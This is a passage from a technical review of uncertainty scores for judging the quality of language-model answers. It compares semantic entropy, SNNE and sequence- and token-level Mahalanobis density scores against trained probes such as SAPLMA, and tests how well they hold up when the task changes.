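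Longer answers contain more details that can differ, so fewer pairs entail each other in both directions. On Llama 3.1's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia passages, the rank correlation between average answer length and the number of meaning groups was 0.83. If all ten samples fall into separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is always $\ln 10$, or 2.30, whether the answers differ in a minor detail or have nothing in common. The version that uses token probabilities can still vary, but it reduces to ordinary entropy over the samples.

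Nguyen and colleagues replace the groups with a graded similarity $f$ between every pair of answers:

$$U_{\text{SNNE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)})}{\tau}\right).$$

SNNE stands for semantic nearest neighbour entropy, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar answers dominate. A higher SNNE means more uncertainty. For example, suppose three answers fall into three separate groups, each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, and $\tau$ is 1. SNNE is −2.03 if the similarity between different answers is 0.9, and −1.60 if it is 0.1. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.10 in both cases.

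On the SQuAD answers, SNNE's AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's overall, and the gap tended to be larger for questions with many groups. This comparison uses one dataset, so differences between tasks can't inflate the result the way they probably do in the LM-Polygraph bands. It shows that semantic entropy loses information that other sampling scores keep. The experiments didn't include density scores, so they don't show whether those would do better on the same answers.

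### Which verdicts on density survive

None of these problems affects the high AUROCs that density scores reached in detecting unfamiliar news articles, stories and chats, because detecting a shift in the data doesn't require quality ratings.

The finding that density scores rank a general model's answers poorly also largely holds across quality metrics. MD and RMD are near zero or negative on CoQA and TriviaQA with AlignScore and on MMLU with accuracy. On translation, neither exceeds 0.10 for any model, language pair or metric, and on XSum neither exceeds 0.11. RDE is less consistent. It scores 0.14 and 0.23 on MMLU, where the metric is accuracy rather than text similarity, and −0.59 on XSum, but the XSum figure comes from one model and one metric on a dataset with hardly any good outputs.

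Density scores trail the alternatives, but by how much is much less certain. Likelihood's lead on translation is large under COMET but almost disappears under AlignScore. DegMat's lead is large under both metrics, though some of its lead under AlignScore may arise because both DegMat and AlignScore use entailment.

The results that favour density either depend more on the choice of metric or rest on a single metric. In Ren and colleagues' pooled summaries, output RMD was better than perplexity by human ratings but only equal to it by ROUGE-1. Human ratings deserve more weight there because ROUGE-1 penalises short summaries. On GSM8K, accuracy reliably measures whether the final answer is right, regardless of the solution's length or wording. The metric is therefore unlikely to explain the moderate success of MD and RMD on those problems, but solution length still could if the models tend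 to write longer solutions for problems they get wrong.

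## Token-level density scores trained on labelled answers

Sequence-level density scores mostly failed to rank a general model's answers in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these scores by measuring distances token by token, using only good answers as the reference, and training a regression to predict quality from the distances. The new scores often beat likelihood and sampling when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, but lose much of that advantage when the task changes.

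### How the method works

The method needs a training set of prompts, the model's own answers to them and a quality rating for each answer. It has four steps:

1. Select the good answers. On SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, an answer counts as good if it exactly matches the reference. On the other datasets, it needs an AlignScore above 0.3.
2. For each layer of the model, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of all the tokens in the good answers.
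3. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. The result for each layer is the average token-level MD, or ATMD. Subtracting a background distance from each token's MD gives ATRMD. The background Gaussian uses tokens that the model generates from the prompts of a background dataset.
4. Train a linear regression to predict the negative of the quality rating from the layer averages. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar distances, so PCA first reduces the averages to ten numbers.

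With $h_{i,j}$ as the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $j$, the average for that layer is

$$\text{ATMD}_j(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(h_{i,j}-\mu_j)^T\,\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(h_{i,j}-\mu_j).$$

PCA and linear regression are both linear, so the final score is a weighted sum of the layer averages plus a constant. The trained versions are called SATMD and SATRMD, where S stands for supervised.

Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the Gaussians on one part of the training set and the regression on the other. Tokens used to fit a Gaussian tend to lie closer to its centre than new tokens do, so using the same answers for both steps would train the regression on distances that are too small. They then refit the Gaussians on the whole training set.

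Two variants also combine the trained scores with likelihood. SATRMD+MSP adds the answer's probability to the regression as a feature, and HUQ-SATRMD uses the hybrid formula described earlier, with SATRMD as the epistemic score.

| | Sequence-level MD in LM-Polygraph | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | One average per answer | One per token |
| Layers | Last | All |
| Reference | All training examples | Tokens from good answers |
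| Final score | The distance itself | A regression trained on quality ratings |

### An example with two layers and three tokens

Suppose a model with two layers and two-dimensional hidden states answers a question about France's capital with the tokens "It", "is" and "Lyon". Each layer's Gaussian has a mean of zero. The variances along the two axes are 4 and 1 in the first layer, and 1 and 1 in the second.

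| Token | Layer 1 state | Layer 1 MD | Layer 2 state | Layer 2 MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| is | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Lyon | (−2, 2) | 5 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Average distance | | 2.33 | | 5.00 |

If the regression has learned a constant of −1 and weights of 0.03 and 0.10, the score for "It is Lyon" is −1 + 0.07 + 0.50 = −0.43, which means a predicted quality of 0.43. If "It is Paris" has average distances of 2.33 and 1.00, its score is −0.83, which means a predicted quality of 0.83, so the system would withhold "It is Lyon" first. With only two layers, PCA isn't needed.

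Averaging the hidden states before measuring the distance would hide much of the problem. In the first layer, the average state is (0, 1), which has an MD of only 1, because "It" and "Lyon" deviate in opposite directions along the first axis. For any fixed Gaussian,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\text{MD}(h_i) = \text{MD}(\bar{h}) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}(h_i-\bar{h})^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h_i-\bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. In the example, 2.33 = 1 + 1.33. The second term measures how much the tokens differ from one another, which is lost when the states are averaged first. (The older scores also fit a different Gaussian, to averaged states, so this is only part of the difference.)

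The regression can give a layer a negative weight if larger distances at that layer go with better answers in the training set. SATMD is therefore better described as a small quality predictor that takes distances as inputs than as simply a distance from good answers.

### Results on familiar datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets. Three test summarisation (XSum, SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail). Four require longer answers: GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and PubMedQA and MedQUAD (both medical). The others are CoQA, SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and MMLU. The training sets had 2,000 or 5,000 answers, except for TruthfulQA's, which had 408.

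They measured quality by accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, by AlignScore on TruthfulQA, CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, and by both AlignScore and ROUGE-L on the other five. The table gives PRRs for Llama on seven datasets, using AlignScore where a dataset has two metrics. The last two columns give each model's mean PRR over all sixteen combinations of dataset and metric. These PRRs cover the whole rejection curve, so they aren't directly comparable with the LM-Polygraph values, which stop at 50% rejection.

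| Score | XSum | MedQUAD | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Mean, Llama | Mean, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.13 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| SAR | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
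| Factoscope | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SAPLMA | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| SATRMD | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

SAPLMA and Factoscope are also trained on labelled answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is true. Factoscope uses more kinds of features, which *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) lists as activation maps, token ranks and token probabilities across layers.

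SATRMD+MSP has the best average for both models. Its lead comes mainly from longer answers, summaries and multiple choice. On the short answers of CoQA and TriviaQA, it does about as well as MSP, which needs no training. On MMLU, it improves greatly on MSP for Llama but not for Gemma, where it scores 0.769 and MSP scores 0.784. On CNN/DailyMail summaries rated by AlignScore, SATRMD+MSP is close to random for both models, while perplexity reaches 0.24 for Llama.

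Vazhentsev and colleagues also applied the method to individual claims in longer outputs from Mistral 7B Instruct and measured AUROC for detecting false claims. SATRMD scored 0.647, slightly above the claim's probability (0.620) but well below CCP (0.716), the likelihood score that uses an entailment model. Combining SATRMD with CCP through HUQ gave 0.750. SAPLMA was close to chance at 0.489.

### What each change contributes

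Measuring distances by token improved MD on every dataset except SAMSum, where the methods did about equally well. The older sequence-level scores were again near or below zero on most datasets. GSM8K was the exception, as in LM-Polygraph, but they still did not beat MSP there. Using middle layers did not fix the sequence-level scores' poor results, though the token-level scores usually did best with those layers.

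Part of this gain may come from having more data to estimate the covariance matrix. The sequence-level scores use one vector per answer, which gives at most 5,000 vectors for Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and only 2,000 on many datasets. If answers average 30 tokens, 2,000 answers give 60,000 token vectors, although tokens from the same answer are not independent. The experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of looking at individual tokens. Fitting the token-level Gaussian on the same number of vectors as the sequence-level one would separate the two.

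Taking tokens only from good answers also helped, most of all on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, where it raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with using tokens from all answers. This supports the suspicion that the LM-Polygraph scores were worse because they used the model's own mistakes as reference material. On MedQUAD, a cut-off of 0.3 worked much better than the alternatives. A cut-off of 0.1 includes wrong answers, and one of 0.8 excludes some right ones. On the other datasets, the cut-off made little difference.

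The regression seems to contribute less to accuracy. SATMD and SATRMD often matched or beat the distance from the single best layer, but finding that layer would require labelled answers. The main benefit of the regression is that it avoids having to choose a layer for each task.

Adding the answer's probability (MSP) raised SATRMD's average from 0.35 to 0.41 for Llama and from 0.37 to 0.45 for Gemma. On TriviaQA, the combination's performance comes mostly from likelihood, since MSP alone scores 0.69 for Llama and SATRMD alone only 0.39. On Llama's MMLU answers, the two are complementary, with MSP scoring 0.41, SATRMD 0.50 and the combination 0.82.

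Adding the probability as a feature doesn't always improve the regression. For Llama on SciQ, it lowered SATMD's PRR from 0.39 to 0.18, although MSP alone scored 0.58. The background Gaussian seems to help here, as SATRMD scored 0.54 both with and without the probability.

With 200 to 500 labelled training answers, the method did only slightly worse on most datasets than with the full training set. The exceptions were SAMSum and MedQUAD. Fewer than 200 answers were enough for it to clearly beat MSP on MedQUAD, GSM8K and MMLU.

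### Running time

The table gives the time each score adds to generating an answer, measured on Llama across all the test sets. The sampling scores used five samples.

| Score | Extra time |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.04% |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 7.6% |
| Factoscope | 300% |
| Semantic entropy | 350% |
| SAR | 700% |

These figures leave out the computation used for training. Generating 2,000 training answers takes about as many model runs as drawing five samples for each of 400 prompts, so a busy system would soon save that much computation by not sampling. RMD needs further runs for the background text. Rating the answers could take much more work if no reference answers exist and people have to write them.

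### The unequal use of labels

Unlike MSP, perplexity, semantic entropy and SAR, SATRMD is trained on quality ratings. Such training can improve many kinds of signal, so comparing SATRMD with these methods doesn't show whether density is a better signal than likelihood or disagreement between sampled answers. The closest comparison is with classifiers trained on the same model's hidden states, such as SAPLMA.

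Unlike SAPLMA, SATRMD+MSP receives the answer's probability, which is an advantage unrelated to density. Without that feature, SATRMD beats SAPLMA on 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and metric for Llama, but on only 7 of 16 for Gemma. The averages are 0.35 against 0.29 for Llama and 0.37 against 0.36 for Gemma, so the evidence that distances are better inputs than the hidden states themselves comes almost entirely from Llama.

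SAPLMA may also have been poorly trained in this comparison, where it scored 0.08 on Llama's CoQA answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained a version that averages middle-layer hidden states over the answer. It scored 0.52 with the same model, dataset and quality metric, using only 1,800 training answers instead of 5,000. The prompts may have differed, but a gap this large suggests the original baseline was too weak.

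A trained score can also learn the biases of the metric used to rate its training answers. Stacey and colleagues found that many of Llama's PubMedQA answers were a bare "yes" or "no", which AlignScore rated low. A regression trained on those ratings can learn to flag that format. MSP tends to give such short answers high confidence, so the low ratings would make MSP look worse whether or not the answers were right.

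Such effects are clearest when training and testing use different metrics. On PubMedQA, Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on AlignScore ratings and obtained an AlignScore PRR of 0.39. When they trained it on ratings from a language-model judge instead, the AlignScore PRR fell to −0.08. They did not repeat this test with SATRMD, but its regression depends on ratings in the same way.

### Training on some datasets and testing on another

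A system will often receive questions unlike its labelled examples. To test this case, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 answers from each of ten datasets and evaluated on an eleventh. They held out five datasets in turn (SAMSum, MedQUAD, TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU), two of which have two metrics. The table shows Llama's average PRR over these five datasets.

| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other datasets |
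|---|---|---|
| MSP (no training) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAR (no training) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SAPLMA | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Factoscope | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.46 | 0.43 |

When trained on datasets other than the one being tested, SATRMD+MSP loses its entire lead over MSP. HUQ-SATRMD stays ahead, which Vazhentsev and colleagues take as a sign that it can generalise broadly. But nearly all of its lead comes from MMLU, where it scores 0.77 and MSP scores 0.41. Without MMLU, the averages are 0.37 for HUQ-SATRMD and 0.36 for MSP. HUQ-SATRMD also scores higher on MMLU when trained on other datasets than when trained on MMLU itself (0.61). This is hard to explain and makes the result a weak basis for general claims.

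### Later comparisons with other trained scores

Three later papers use the method as a baseline. The figures below come from models released in 2024 with three to nine billion parameters, so they are only a limited guide to larger or newer models.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, which has the same first author as the token-level paper, proposes RAUQ, an untrained score that combines token probabilities with attention weights. For each token, it uses the weight the model gives the preceding token when computing the current token's next hidden state. The table gives mean PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets.

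| Score | Main input | Same dataset | Held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention and token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| SATRMD+MSP | Distances and answer probability | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| RAUQ | Attention and token probabilities, no training | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MSP | Answer probability, no training | 0.37 | 0.37 |

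Sheeps, an ensemble of classifiers trained on hidden states, beats SATRMD+MSP when the training and test data match, as do the better attention-based methods. SATRMD+MSP transfers best of the trained scores, but at 0.28 it is worse than MSP, even though the answer's probability is one of its inputs. It beats MSP on only three of the ten held-out datasets (XSum, SAMSum and MMLU). TAD also takes less compute to run. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024), which introduced TAD, reports an overhead of 0.1% to 0.8%.

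SATMD+MSP also ranked in the middle of the trained scores in an independent comparison. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, tested it on twelve datasets of questions and factual statements, using AUROC. They also tested their own score, SIVR, which comes from a small network trained on how much each token's hidden states vary between layers.

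| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.660 | 0.653 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| SATMD+MSP | 0.712 | 0.746 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| TAD | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| SIVR | 0.795 | 0.809 |

SATMD+MSP scores higher than the untrained scores for both models but lower than SAPLMA, which here uses only the last token's hidden state. Srey and colleagues conclude that hidden states are more informative than the distances computed from them. But they tested MD without a background Gaussian, and SATRMD was the better version in the original experiments. On MMLU, SATMD+MSP scored 0.47 and 0.48, below chance, whereas its PRR for the base Llama 3.1 8B had been 0.84. Most of the other scores in this study were also near chance on MMLU, so the difference probably comes from the models, prompts or labels rather than the distances.

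### Larger changes of task

Training on ten datasets and testing on an eleventh is a fairly mild form of shift, because the ten usually include something similar. Stacey and colleagues built a harder set of tests called ProbeDrift, which keeps the number of training answers fixed but changes where they come from. The training answers come first from the test dataset, then from a mixture of other datasets, then from one other dataset for the same task, then from several datasets for a different task, and finally from just one dataset for a different task. The table gives average PRRs on SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, with Llama 3.1 8B listed first and Gemma 2 9B second.

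| Score | Same dataset | Mixture of others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.33 | −0.11 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.34 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.52 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.59 | −0.14 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.53 | −0.08 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
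| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| MSP | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

Even on familiar datasets, the hybrids barely beat MSP. On unfamiliar ones, the only trained score that beats MSP is HUQ-SATMD for Llama when trained on the mixture, at 0.59 to 0.57. That gap is too small to matter, since these are single training runs. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the mixture test with SAPLMA, the standard deviation of its three-dataset average across runs was 0.03. Using two or four times as much training data gave similar results overall, so the small training sets probably don't explain the failures.

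HUQ-SATRMD does much worse than MSP under the larger shifts, even though MSP is one of its components. This is probably because HUQ uses the trained score to decide which answers are familiar and should be ranked by likelihood alone. If the regression gives misleading scores on a new task, HUQ applies the likelihood ranking to the wrong answers.

On long answers and summaries (PubMedQA, XSum and CNN/DailyMail), SATRMD+MSP averaged 0.17 for Llama and 0.21 for Gemma when trained and tested on the same dataset, while SAPLMA reached 0.32 for both. On unfamiliar data, every score was close to chance when trained and tested with AlignScore. MSP was no better, at −0.01 and −0.10, so likelihood isn't a safe fallback for these tasks.

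Hidden states still carry signals of correctness on new tasks. Stacey and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on each dataset separately could tell good answers from bad ones, but the relationship between hidden states and correctness changed from one dataset to another. Distance-based scores may also mostly reflect the change of task. If the Gaussians describe correct trivia answers, all the tokens of a summary may be far from them, whether the summary is good or bad.

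Stacey and colleagues use that property in their method, Hybrid Back-Off, which converts the MSP and SAPLMA scores to ranks and combines them. It ranks an answer's Mahalanobis distance against those of the training answers and gives MSP more weight as the distance grows. An answer farther out than 20% of the training answers gets a weight of 0.7 on MSP and 0.3 on SAPLMA, and one farther out than half of them is scored by MSP alone. On the short-answer datasets, Hybrid Back-Off scores 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma after training on the same dataset, better than any score in the table. Under the three largest shifts, it matches MSP exactly, at 0.57 and 0.64. On long answers, it falls back on a likelihood score that is no better than chance.
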